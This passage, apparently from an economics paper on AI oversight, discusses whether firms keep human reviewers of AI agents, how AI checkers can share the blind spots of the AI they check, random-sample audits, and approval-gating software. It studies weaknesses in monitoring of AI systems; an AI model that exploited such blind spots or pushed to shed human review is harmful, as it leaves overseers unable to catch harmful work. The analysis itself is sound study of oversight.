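With the good checker, the system is worthwhile for any firm that bears more than about 6% of the harm. Society is also better off than with full human review, because people spend their time on the tasks most likely to be harmful.

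The poor checker might share the blind spots of the AI that did the work. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checking can create false confidence for this reason. A firm may not know which kind of checker it has, since a harmful task the checker misses looks like a safe one. It could find out by having people also review a random sample of tasks, but with harm this rare the sample would have to be large.

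Software can reduce the delays that oversight causes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes systems that hold back an action until a person approves it but continue with work that does not depend on that action. If a system has to stop all its work while it waits, the delays give companies a reason to put fewer actions under human oversight.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that the need for company directors to oversee decisions will fade as machines become better than people at more tasks, including monitoring. If so, a firm with little human oversight could be safer than its rivals, and its success would not mean that competition had rewarded cutting corners. But someone has to verify that the machines are better, and a firm that saves money by dropping its human reviewers has a reason to accept weak evidence. Better monitoring also does not determine whose interests the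 firm serves, which is the main concern of Critch and of Kulveit and colleagues.

### Profits that pay for care

A firm that earns rent, meaning profit beyond what it needs to stay in business, can keep its reviewers even if its rivals dismiss theirs, much as leading AI developers could afford to pause work in 2026. It must be able to protect that profit from new competitors, for example through a trusted name or exclusive data.

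Catalini and colleagues expect AI to let one person operate at the scale of a traditional startup, so many more firms could enter a market. Prices could then fall until careful firms can no longer cover their costs, as in the model by Basu and colleagues.

Whoever controls the firm must also want to spend its excess profit on oversight. An AI manager told only to maximize profit would pass that money on to the owners. To keep costly oversight, the owners would have to require it in the manager's instructions and keep that requirement when a cheaper rival appears.
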